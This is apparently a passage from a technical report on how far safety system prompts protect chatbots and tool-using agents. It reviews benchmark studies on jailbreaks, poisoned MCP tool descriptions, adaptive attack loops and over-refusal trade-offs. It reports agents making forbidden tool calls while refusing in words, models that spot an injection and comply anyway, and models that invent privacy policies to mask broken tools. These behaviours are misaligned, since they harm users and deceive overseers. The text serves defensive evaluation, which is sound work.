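Recent models vary widely in how consistently they follow the hierarchy. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on more than 2,300 conflicts. On average, the models followed the system prompt over the user in 84.6% of cases, but followed the user's task over instructions in tool output in only 69.6%. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

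The wording of the rule made a large difference. On a shared set of conflicts, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. Qwen 3 235B improved from 33.1% to 70.6%, while GPT 5.4 had little room to improve. A still stricter version, which also prescribed the exact refusal, scored 85.0%. To pass under that version, models had to both keep the rule and give the prescribed refusal, so the lower score does not show that they broke the original rule more often.

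Compliance also depended on the kind of restriction. Models kept to a list of permitted topics in 97.1% of cases, which supports limiting the pharmacies' chatbot to opening hours and prescription collection. They obeyed a ban on one specific tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. Operators should therefore not rely on an instruction to stop an agent from using its tools in an emergency.

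Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes it possible to see where compliance breaks down. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) distinguishes three steps: the model has to identify the relevant instructions, decide which takes priority, and write an answer that respects that decision. The pharmacies' chatbot could fail by overlooking the ban on dose advice, by deciding that the customer's wishes outrank it, or by recognising that the ban takes priority and giving a dose anyway.

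The researchers inserted up to eight harmless exchanges between a system rule and a conflicting request, then examined the reasoning of three models. Failures generally increased with the number of exchanges. In tests of simple rules about the form of an answer, Qwen3.6-35B at first mostly misjudged which instruction had priority, but in longer conversations it increasingly overlooked the system rule. In the safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reached the right decision in its reasoning but then broke the rule in its answer, for example by repeating a secret code that it had just noted it must not reveal.

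In a small demonstration with Gemma 4 31B, the system prompt required English and the user asked for French. The model kept to English in 61.7% of trials after one inserted exchange and in none after eight. Yet when asked whether the request broke a rule, the same model almost always answered correctly, even in the long conversations. An operator whose customers have long chats should therefore test a safe-mode prompt late in a conversation as well as at the start.

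Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build two fixes that need no training. In one, a second run of the model checks the incoming text for conflicts and, if it finds one, inserts a warning and restarts the answer. In the other, the model reviews its draft and rewrites it if necessary. Reviewing the draft cut failures on the simple rules by 81% to 99% across three models, but increased the typical response time by 48%.

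The repairs helped less against attacks that another model revised after each failure. For GPT-5.3, the better of the two repairs reduced successful attacks by 45%. The check on incoming text had flagged almost all the attacks that still succeeded, so the model had usually received a warning and broken the rule anyway. A warning is text in the same sequence as the original instruction, and it doesn't guarantee compliance either.

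Better training examples may close some of the remaining gaps. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) reports that two existing training sets contained no conflicts between two complete tasks, such as translating a message and answering the question inside it. The researchers generated 9,544 artificial examples and trained two small models on them. On a measure that compares performance with and without a conflict, the models improved by 34.3 and 19.4 percentage points, with little change on ordinary tasks. The researchers did not test attacks adapted to the trained models, and say they do not know whether the gains would survive them.

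A prompt alone cannot guarantee a model's behaviour while the harmful behaviour remains possible and untrusted text arrives through the same channel as the prompt. No published fix removes this limit. Designs that separate instructions from data outside the model are a different kind of control. How much a prompt protects depends on how likely the harmful behaviour was to begin with, how much each hostile sentence raises that likelihood, and how much text the service accepts. These factors differ between products, so a bypass might take one message or several hundred attempts, and an operator can find out only by testing the model it runs.

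## Tests with fixed harmful requests

Several research teams have tested safety prompts by sending a model the same requests with and without one. They chose the requests in advance and did not revise them when the model refused. Since only the safety prompt changed, it probably caused any consistent difference in the answers.

### The self-reminder

In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) tested a short text telling ChatGPT to be responsible and to avoid harmful or misleading content. Part of the text goes before the user's message and part after it. The researchers collected jailbreaks from a public website, kept the 58 that worked more than 20% of the time against undefended ChatGPT, and combined each with ten harmful instructions. They ran the resulting 580 attacks five times on each of four models.

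| Model | Attack success without the reminder | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% |

Vicuna remained easy to attack even with the reminder. Its developers had not emphasised safety in training, and Xie and colleagues suggest that a reminder can only bring out values a model has already learned. Llama 2 had little room to improve because it resisted most of the attacks without the reminder. The reminder helped most with ChatGPT, which had learned to refuse harmful requests but often complied when attacked.

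The reminder protected ChatGPT less well when the researchers used only its opening part or only its closing part, so a safe-mode prompt placed only before the conversation may achieve less than the full reminder did. The researchers had discarded jailbreaks that rarely worked, so the 67.2% success rate is higher than it would have been for the website's whole collection.

The reminder hardly affected ChatGPT's performance on ordinary language tasks such as translation and summarising. The largest drop was about four percentage points, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. But none of these tasks involved sensitive subjects, so the tests did not measure whether the reminder made ChatGPT refuse legitimate questions about, say, medicines or crime.

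In the original study, the reminder did little against some attacks. One multi-step attack got ChatGPT to reveal an email address, correct or not, about 90% of the time without the reminder and about 80% with it. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) retested the reminder on GPT-3.5 and reports that it cut the success rate of known, handwritten jailbreaks from 51.3% to 35.9%. But for each of two methods of automatically rewording requests, the success rate fell by only 5.6 percentage points. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (2026) tested the reminder on diffusion language models, which fill in a passage in stages instead of writing it from left to right. The reminder gave no reliable protection, and on one set of requests attacks succeeded more often with it. The fall from 67.2% to 19.3%, measured on one collection of jailbreaks from 2023, is therefore a poor guide to how well the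 reminder would work against others.

### Harmful aims hidden in long texts

Most current models refuse requests that state a harmful purpose openly, so a safety prompt has little room to improve their behavior on such requests. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) used a harder test, in which the model has to infer the harmful aim from pieces of a text because no single passage states it. They took 100 harmful requests from a public collection and presented each in three arrangements and at three text lengths, for a total of 900 cases per model. Models that almost always behaved safely when the request appeared in full often carried it out when they had to infer it.

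The researchers then gave three OpenAI models a system prompt that asked them to consider the potential harm of the combined information before responding, and changed nothing else. To measure over-refusal, they also tested the same models on 100 benign but sensitive queries at three text lengths, with and without the prompt.

| Model | Safe responses without the prompt | Safe responses with it | Benign requests refused without it | Benign requests refused with it |
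|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% | 97% | 4.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 76% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 99% | 2.3% | 13.3% |

Unsafe responses fell sharply, from 22% to 1% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 24% for GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 still carried out almost a quarter of the harmful requests, even though its prompt told it to look for harm. An operator that used the same prompt with both models would get very different levels of protection.

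The prompt's effect on refusals of benign requests also varied by model. GPT-5.2 refused nearly six times as many with the prompt as without it. GPT-4.1 appears to have refused fewer, but the drop was from about ten refusals to five across 300 test cases, which could easily be chance.

Both measures may overstate how well the prompt works. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how fully it met the harmful request, and Fu and colleagues counted only a 5 as unsafe. An answer that gave away most of the dangerous information could score 4 and count as safe, so a prompt that only led the model to leave out some details would seem to have solved the problem. For the benign queries, they counted only complete refusals against the model, even though a partial reply could withhold half of what the user needed.

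The prompt also suited the test unusually well, because it told the models to do the check they had been skipping. The researchers could write it because they already knew how the models were failing. The pharmacies' staff would not know this in their first hour, so they would have to write a more general warning, which this experiment did not test.

### More caution or better judgement

Zheng and colleagues' measurements inside small models suggested that a safety prompt makes a model readier to refuse without helping it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, looked for the same pattern in models' answers with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study decisions such as whether a witness recognises a face. The calculation starts from *H*, the share of unsafe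 requests that the model refuses, and *F*, the share of safe requests that it refuses:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means the model's refusals distinguish better between unsafe and safe requests. A lower *c* means the model is more likely to refuse both kinds of request.

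Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with 72 system prompts, which differed in their aim (for example, to refuse unsafe requests, to answer directly or to ask for clarification) and in how clearly they stated it. The aim had a much larger and more consistent effect on *c* than on *d′*. In every model, *c* was lower with prompts that stressed refusal (0.302 on average) than with prompts that stressed answering (0.553). If *d′* stayed at 2.4, roughly the average in the study, lowering *c* from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4.0% to 6.7%.

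The researchers replaced a vague prompt with one that stated concrete conditions, then added a default action for uncertain cases. Each change made the models more inclined to refuse, but *d′* barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.35 and then 2.41. It varied far more between models, so an operator that can switch to a model with better judgement may gain more from that than from rewording the prompt.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) shows the same pattern in a single model. In its test on the XSTest questions, a safety prompt raised refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5% and refusals of safe ones from 13.2% to 24.0%. By the formulas above, *d′* rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 while *c* fell from 0.44 to −0.04, so most of the apparent gain in safety came from a greater overall tendency to refuse.

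The trade-off between safety and helpfulness is sometimes better than this. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes the developer's own test of its model on 500 adversarial requests, each paired with a harmless twin. The system message raised the model's safety score from 55.4 to 67.0 out of 100. On the harmless twins, the model scored 97.4 for helpfulness without the message, and the developer calls its performance with the message exceptionally good. In other tests the trade-off is much worse. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports limited and inconsistent gains from safety prompts in models that take images as well as text. One model with such a prompt refused 43.7% of the benign requests in one set.

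In the long-text study, GPT-4.1's safe responses rose by 56 percentage points with no increase in needless refusals, which also looks like more than extra caution. A prompt may improve judgement when it points the model to a specific check it would otherwise skip. The comparison is loose, however, because Fu and colleagues scored how far an answer fulfilled the request, while Gupta and Tanwisuth counted refusals.

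When only refusals are counted, a safe alternative to dangerous instructions registers as a failure to refuse. A small model labeled the answers, and a human who checked 105 of them agreed with 72 of its labels. Ten of the models each received 850 requests, but the three most advanced, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received no more than 30. The finding is therefore much better supported for open models than for the strongest commercial ones.

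### Short warnings, long rulebooks

A small student experiment compared three prompts: a brief request to be helpful, honest and harmless, a list of eight general principles, and thirty lines of specific rules. On an open model with little safety training, all three greatly increased refusals of harmful requests. The brief prompt also caused the most needless refusals, perhaps because it didn't specify the limits.

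With a suitable prompt, this model's refusals of harmful requests came within 5% of a safety-trained counterpart's, and it refused far fewer harmless requests. This does not show that prompting can replace safety training, because the two models had different underlying architectures, the student ran each test only three times, and the results for harmless requests varied widely between runs. In a further test on three commercial models, the brief prompt no longer performed clearly better than the others, and no prompt style was best for all three models.

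Models also follow longer system prompts less reliably, even when nobody is trying to bypass them. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took the system prompt of a text adventure game, added between one and twenty simple rules, each telling the model to output certain words under certain conditions, and then sent messages that triggered the rules. Models followed a few rules reasonably well, but the pass rates of all five models tested fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. Models trained to reason before answering did better, but they also declined.

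Mu and colleagues found that system prompts collected from two public platforms contained an average of 5.1 rules each that a tester could mark as kept or broken. A safe-mode instruction usually joins existing rules like these. The pharmacies' chatbot may already have rules about tone, language, branch details and prescriptions, and the new ban on dose advice would compete with them for the model's attention. The ban might also make the model less likely to follow an older rule, such as one about customers' privacy.

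The models in this test date from early 2025 or before, so current models may not start to fail until a much higher point. Even so, a test of a safe-mode prompt should use the full system prompt that will be used with customers. In an emergency, staff could remove rules that don't matter at the time, such as those about style, as well as adding new ones.

### Tests that combine or confuse several defences

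Some comparisons that include a safety prompt do not isolate its effect. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tested small open models, with one to seven billion weights, against attacks gathered from forums, code repositories and research. They compared five defences. One was a system prompt with explicit prohibitions and a statement that users could not override them. The others were a filter for suspicious phrases, a comparison with known attacks, a vote among several answers, and a review of each answer by a separate model.

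With the system prompt in place, attacks almost never succeeded against two of the models, but about 39% succeeded against Llama 3.2 3B. The separate reviewer gave the best results overall. The study cannot show how much the system prompt helped, because the researchers used different attacks for the undefended and defended tests. When Llama 3.2 3B had no defence, none of the 94 attacks in one set succeeded, but 36 of 73 (49%) did in another. The 39% looks like a serious deterioration compared with the first set and a modest improvement compared with the second. Only one of the same 73 attacks succeeded against an undefended small version of DeepSeek-R1, which was one of the two models with near-perfect results.

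Khan, K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, made a cleaner comparison, but they tested a safety prompt together with keyword rules that add further guidance, marks around untrusted text and a filter on answers. On a fresh set of 300 test items, this package significantly reduced unsafe results in the two weakest of six models, from 12.9% to 7.1% and from 10.2% to 3.6%, and had no significant effect on the other four. As with the self-reminder, models that already refused most harmful requests had less to gain. The prompt's own contribution is unknown, and marking the untrusted text was enough by itself to stop the planted instructions in that set.

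Attempts to reduce over-refusal may make a model comply with more harmful requests, as tests of an earlier version of the package suggest. The researchers had an AI model propose changes to the prompt, and they accepted two clauses discouraging needless refusals after tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. They then tried the package on GPT-5.3-Codex, which complied with 1.3% of harmful requests without any package, 5.3% with the original package and 10.7% with the new clauses added. The sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant, but the unsafe answers appeared on several sets of requests, and Khan and colleagues concluded that such clauses act as permissions. Staff who soften a safe-mode prompt after complaints should therefore repeat the tests with harmful requests, even if the new wording seems only to make the chatbot more helpful.

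The same study shows that refusals are easy to miscount. In one comparison, a program that looked for refusals at the start of each answer agreed with an AI judge only 52% of the time, largely because it missed refusals that suggested doing something else. Similarly, a pharmacy that searched its chatbot's records for apologies would miss refusals that only referred customers to a pharmacist.

### From test results to live traffic

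An operator cannot tell from test rates alone whether a safety prompt is worth using, because it also has to know how many harmful and benign requests it receives. Suppose that GPT-5.2 gets 1,000 harmful requests and 100,000 benign but sensitive ones, and that the rates from the long-text study apply.

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 220 | 10 | 210 fewer |
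| Wrongful refusals | 2,300 | 13,300 | 11,000 more |

The prompt causes about 52 wrongful refusals for each harmful answer it prevents. An operator might accept that ratio to block instructions for weapons but not mildly offensive jokes.

The balance between harmful answers prevented and wrongful refusals depends heavily on the mix of requests. With equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, the same prompt would prevent about two harmful answers for each additional wrongful refusal. With 1,000 benign requests for each harmful one, it would cause more than 500 additional wrongful refusals for each harmful answer prevented. Researchers often test with similar numbers of harmful and benign requests, which can make a cautious prompt look much better than it would in a service where almost all requests are benign.

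The rates may also differ in live use. The long-text study used harmful requests that models handle badly. GPT-5.2 was already safe almost every time the request appeared in full, so if most harmful requests in live traffic are blunt, the prompt will prevent far fewer than 210 harmful answers per thousand, and wrongful refusals would not fall in proportion. However, the researchers chose the benign queries because they were sensitive. The refusal rate for questions about opening hours is probably much lower, so an operator cannot assume that 13.3% applies to all its customers.

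Test conditions also differ from those in a working product. Fu and colleagues put their harmful material into unrelated books and asked a fixed question at the end, whereas a real chatbot has a system prompt, retrieved documents and conversations with many turns. Many of the harmful requests in such tests have also been public for years, and developers may have trained their models to refuse them. A model could therefore do better on these requests than on new requests for the same things.

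A more basic problem for the pharmacies is that nearly all these experiments measure whether a model refuses requests that are harmful in themselves, while the pharmacies' customers ask legitimate questions and get dangerous answers. A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller would belong on the benign list, where a refusal counts as an error. To find out whether the safe-mode prompt stops the wrong doses, the pharmacies would need a list of real questions about medicines, with pharmacist-checked answers. Staff could prepare this list before any incident, then test the model on it with and without the prompt before switching the prompt on for everyone.

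A fixed list of requests can give a good estimate of a prompt's average effect on requests of those kinds. It cannot measure how well the prompt resists someone who rewrites a refused request, because the test stops at the refusal. GPT-5.2's 1% failure rate applies to a single attempt. If each new version of a request had an independent 1% chance of success, a user who tried 69 versions would have an even chance of getting a harmful answer, and one who learned from the refusals might need far fewer.

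## Tests of agents that use tools

An agent can do harm through its actions even when its written reply looks safe. Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot has tools to look up customers' records and send emails, and a stranger asks for a list of another customer's prescriptions. The chatbot could email the list to the stranger and then reply that it must protect customers' privacy. A test that checked only the reply would count this as a refusal.

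An agent's software lets the model act by giving it a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. To use one, the model writes a short structured request called a *tool call*, such as the name of a records tool followed by a customer number. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation. The model generates tool calls the same way it generates replies, so a safety prompt can influence both. But outsiders may have written the tools' descriptions as well as their results, so either can contain an indirect prompt injection.

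### Refusing in words while acting

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models as assistants in six fields, including drug trials, finance and law. The models had mock tools that returned invented sensitive records. Most improper requests came with a simple jailbreak, such as a false claim of authority or a made-up emergency. A program checked every tool call against a list of forbidden actions, so the main results did not depend on another model's judgement.

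The researchers used three versions of the system prompt. The neutral version told the model to use its tools to help with the user's request. The safety-reinforced version added three sentences telling the model to check that each action was authorised, leave sensitive personal data alone without explicit permission, and refuse and explain why instead of going ahead. The tool-encouraging version told the model to call tools first and use them proactively. The table shows how often each model made no forbidden call.

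| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety-reinforced prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

The three sentences of safety wording improved every model's results by 15 to 42 percentage points, but every model except Claude still made forbidden calls in at least 27% of the tests.

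In 219 tests with the safety wording, about 5% of the total, the model made a forbidden call and then refused in its final reply. Some of these cases may be less serious than they sound, since a model might fetch records, detect sensitive content and then withhold the records. But refusing after the call is too late if the tool sends an email or moves money.

Staff who monitor an agent by reading its replies can be falsely reassured by a written refusal, because the agent may make the forbidden call anyway. With the safety wording, the share of refusals that accompanied a forbidden call ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek. With the tool-encouraging prompt, it reached 79% for GPT-5.2. Many operators have good reason to encourage tool use, because they want the chatbot to look things up instead of guessing. Cartagena and Teixeira did not test the two kinds of wording together, but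 staff should probably remove any such encouragement while an agent's safe-mode prompt is on.

Most of the improvement came from models using tools less often. GPT-5.2 used no tools in 22% of tests with the neutral prompt and in 67% with the safety wording. Among the tests where it did use a tool, the share with no forbidden call rose only from 11% to 15%. The drop in tool use alone would explain about 40 of the model's 42 percentage points of improvement.

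Avoiding tools was a good response in these tests because the requests were improper. A working agent gets mostly legitimate requests and can't do its job without its tools. The study also included some legitimate requests, but it used them to check the scoring for false alarms, not to measure how much useful work the safety wording prevented. As in Gupta and Tanwisuth's chat tests, the safety wording mostly made models more cautious.

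*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared how five open models handled the same harmful aims in ordinary chat and with tools available. Between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. Safety wording reduced this share from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, from 37% to 11% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3 14B, but hardly changed it for Mistral 7B. The requests in the tool version also named specific tools, so their wording may explain part of the difference from chat.

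The researchers also measured an internal signal associated with refusal. In four of the five models it was weaker when tools were available. Restoring the signal to its level in chat eliminated between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. In most of these cases the model made no call. At least 80% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with tools still register that a request is harmful, but that this leads to refusal less reliably, and that much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available. If the pharmacies tested their safe-mode prompt before giving the chatbot tools, they would therefore have to test it again.

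The new tests should cover replies as well as tool calls. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open models harmful requests, each with a web address, and a tool for reading the page. The models wrote a refusal alongside about a third of their tool calls for these requests. Mistral 7B called the tool for only 7.8% of the harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67.2% of them, mostly from information learned in training. A test of tool calls alone would have made it look very safe.

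Nawal and colleagues also tried a safety warning in the system prompt together with a tool description that discouraged unsafe use. Across six of the models, this reduced the average share of harmful requests that led to a tool call from 57.4% to 43.2%, though the share rose slightly for one model.

### Attacks hidden in tools

Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The tool's provider runs a server that supplies the tool's description and results. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, inspected popular software for building agents and found none that checked these descriptions for hostile instructions before passing them to the model. A weather tool's description could therefore include an instruction that the agent must read the user's private files before giving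 a forecast.

Users may not notice that an agent has followed a hidden instruction. *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ordinary tasks, using tools with poisoned descriptions. GPT-4o carried out the hidden instruction in 99.7% of runs and completed the user's task in 99.8%. Customers reported the pharmacies' wrong doses because they could see them, but a customer who got a correct forecast would have no reason to report the weather tool.

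Some newer models resist these attacks far better. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models with the same system prompt. They counted an attack as successful if the agent made the tool call the attacker wanted. The success rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

With agents too, recognising an attack does not always stop a model from carrying it out. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, but in four of those it identified the prompt injection in words and then made the call anyway. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a jailbreak and then tried to read four passwords and keys, reasoning that the system's access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The controls blocked the calls in that run, but another operator's system might have no such controls.

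*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested a safety prompt on agents that used real MCP servers for tasks such as financial analysis and web search. The researchers added one attack to each task, producing 245 cases that covered 20 types of attack. They ran 13 models on these cases with and without the prompt, which told the model to refuse malicious requests, to stop before dangerous commands or attempts to obtain passwords, and to watch for unusual tool calls.

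The average attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker achieved their aim, fell from 39.88% to 38.65%. This drop of 1.2 percentage points amounts to 39 fewer successful attacks over all 3,185 combinations of model and case, and is small enough to be due to chance.

But the results differed widely by type of attack. The table gives averages over the 13 models. The rates under the safety prompt are calculated from the changes that Zong and colleagues report.

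| Type of attack | How it works | Success without the prompt | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code execution | The user's input gets the agent to run harmful commands | 26.2% | 4.6% |
| Credential theft | The user's input gets the agent to extract passwords or keys | 41.9% | 20.5% |
| Remote access control | The user's input gets the agent to open lasting unauthorised access | 13.1% | 2.3% |
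| Preference manipulation | A tool's description uses biased wording so that the agent will choose it | 47.6% | 54.9% |
| Function overlapping | A malicious tool has a name similar to a trusted one | 50.2% | 59.5% |

The published reductions of about 21% for malicious code execution and credential theft are in percentage points. The prompt cut successful code attacks by about four-fifths and successful thefts by about half. These two types and remote access control make up only 29 of the 245 cases. Attacks of these three types succeeded 67 fewer times with the prompt, while attacks of the other 17 types succeeded 28 more times in total. The largest increase, 23 points for the misuse of excessive privileges, comes from a single case in which three of the 13 models did worse.

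The effect also depended on the model. With the prompt, attacks succeeded less often against seven models, and the largest drop was 9.0 points, for o4-mini. They succeeded more often against the other six, including all four open models, although for one of the six the increase was only 0.01 points. The largest increase was 5.3 points, for Kimi K2.

In the three types that improved most, the attack was visible in the user's request, and the safety prompt described the kind of harm it would cause. Zong and colleagues put the prompt directly before the user's request instead of in the system prompt, which may have made it more effective against such attacks. An operator's safe-mode prompt could therefore do worse.

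With a disguised tool, the user's request is innocent and the agent must work out which of two similar tools is genuine. A general warning doesn't help it do that. In another of the study's cases, the user asks about holdings in Johnson & Johnson, but a poisoned tool description changes the company to Tesla. The tool call looks routine, so an agent watching for dangerous commands sees nothing suspicious.

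Zong and colleagues do not explain why the prompt made some attacks more successful. Telling the model to be careful may make a malicious tool that is described as reliable look like the safer choice.

Prompts have also failed to stop many attacks delivered through tool results. *AgentSentry* (2026) tested a defence that tries to keep the agent on its task by repeating the user's instruction. Attacks still succeeded 18.6% of the time on average against GPT-4o and 29.8% against Qwen3-Max.

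*Mind the GAP* fits the same pattern. Its requests were openly improper, and the safety wording often led models to decline before they used any tool. Once a model had started using tools, the wording had little effect on which calls it made. The two studies used different models and attacks, so the comparison is rough.

For the pharmacies, a safe-mode prompt might stop the chatbot from fetching records for a stranger who asks for them directly. It would do much less if someone had tampered with the description of a stock-checking tool. The staff would then do better to remove the agent's access to the tool, which works whether or not the model follows instructions. Cohere's ready-made safe mode, STRICT, is not available to agents because it does not apply to requests with tools. Like the chat tests, these studies mostly used attacks fixed in advance.

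### Refusals that hide a fault

Safety wording can also make an agent misreport why it failed. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, gave four models routine requests for business data, such as an employee's department or a patient's allergies. The tools failed silently, reporting success but returning an empty, incomplete or meaningless result. The correct response was to tell the user that the system had returned no usable data.

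With a neutral system prompt, the models invented a policy reason in one of 396 valid runs. Singh then added instructions to prioritise privacy and data security and not to share restricted or confidential information. With these instructions, the models invented reasons in 15 of 380 runs, or about 4%. In one of these 15 runs, the user asked for a patient's allergy history and the model replied that it could not access medical records because of privacy and security protocols. The tool was in fact broken, and no rule in the prompt or the tool descriptions restricted those records.

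This can mislead people looking for the cause of an incident. Suppose the pharmacies' chatbot recommended dangerous doses because its medicines database had started returning incomplete entries and the chatbot was filling the gaps itself. After the staff switch on a safe-mode prompt, the chatbot answers some questions by saying that safety policy prevents it from sharing the information. An investigator reading the transcripts could easily take these answers as proof that the prompt is working. But the database would still be broken, and the wrong doses might return when the staff removed the prompt.

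Nine of the 15 invented reasons concerned medical records, and the other six involved other sensitive material, such as contracts and personal profiles. None came from the financial tools or the stock-checking tool. Investigators should therefore expect the problem in a business like a pharmacy. The tests used older models from the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families, and newer models may behave differently.

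Transcripts can also mislead investigators when there is no safety prompt. Under the neutral prompt, the models treated the failed result as real information in 56.6% of runs, for example by telling the user that a customer had no profile. Invented policy reasons were far less common under either prompt. But an unexpected "no record found" may lead someone to check the database, whereas a refusal on privacy grounds looks like correct behavior.

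Investigators can catch both errors by comparing each reply with what the tool returned, if the operator keeps the raw results. Singh suggests automatically flagging any reply that mentions policy or privacy after a tool has returned nothing useful. This check raised no false alarms on the neutral runs, but it missed the one invented reason because the model had worded it differently. An operator with a safe-mode prompt would have to adjust the check, because the prompt gives the model real rules to cite.

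An investigator without the record of tool calls can also make the opposite error and conclude that data stayed private when it did not. In some of Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, GPT-5.2 blacked out personal details in its written reply but included them in its tool calls.

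## Tests with attackers who adapt

A fixed test stops at the first refusal, but a real attacker can change the request and send it again. Security researchers call an attack *adaptive* if a person or program keeps revising it to get past a particular defence. Safety prompts that block nearly all fixed attacks often fail against adaptive ones.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose that each attempt to get past a safe-mode prompt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The chance that all of *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

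1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 300 has about a 95% chance.

A large improvement in a single-attempt test can therefore do little to stop a patient attacker. If a safe-mode prompt cuts the chance that an attempt succeeds from 10% to 1%, it prevents 90% of the harm from people who try once. But someone who wants a 95% chance of success needs 299 attempts instead of 29, which a program can still make easily.

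Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It can overstate the attacker's success because some requests are much harder to get answered than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula for a single request and confirms that it fits data from repeated jailbreak attempts. It also shows that the average success rate over many requests rises more slowly if a few requests almost never succeed. For example, suppose half of all harmful requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have no chance. The average chance is 1%, but after 100 attempts at each request the attacker has succeeded with only 43% of them, and can never succeed with more than half.

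Results for Claude Opus 4.5 show this slower rise. Strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. Earlier work fitted such curves with a power law, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates do not follow a clean one. Operators should therefore be wary of extrapolating from 100 attempts to 10,000.

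The formula can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success, because it uses the same *p* for every attempt. An attacker who learns from refusals raises *p* over successive attempts, and only a test with such an attacker can measure by how much.

### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is an unusually thorough test with adaptive attackers, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. It covers 12 published defences, most of whose original papers reported attack success rates near zero.

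All their attacks followed the same loop: propose text, score the result, and use the most promising attempts to write the next ones. In one automated method, a language model rewrote earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries per task. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model during the attack, with 32 sessions of five rounds for each target. A third method used the defended model's internal calculations to adjust the attack text, but the researchers applied it to only one defence. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked defended models for $20,000 in prizes.

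These attackers had advantages that a pharmacy customer would lack. The researchers assumed they had ample computing power, and some of the automated attackers saw the probabilities the model gave to possible answers or a filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence is not secure if a day of rented computing can overcome it. Their results are therefore good evidence of whether a determined attacker can break a defence, but weaker evidence of how often anyone will do so.

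Three of the 12 defences were prompts, and two of these aim to stop the model from following planted instructions. *Spotlighting* marks trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it, while *Prompt Sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The researchers tested both on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which tool results contain hostile instructions. Each cell of the table gives the share of tasks in which AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded, followed by the share in which the automated search succeeded.

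| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, then 100% | 28%, then 99% | 21%, then 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, then 100% | 28%, then 99% | 25%, then 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5%, then 96% | 1%, then 99% | 4%, then 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, then 75% | 0%, then 47% | 0%, then 69% |

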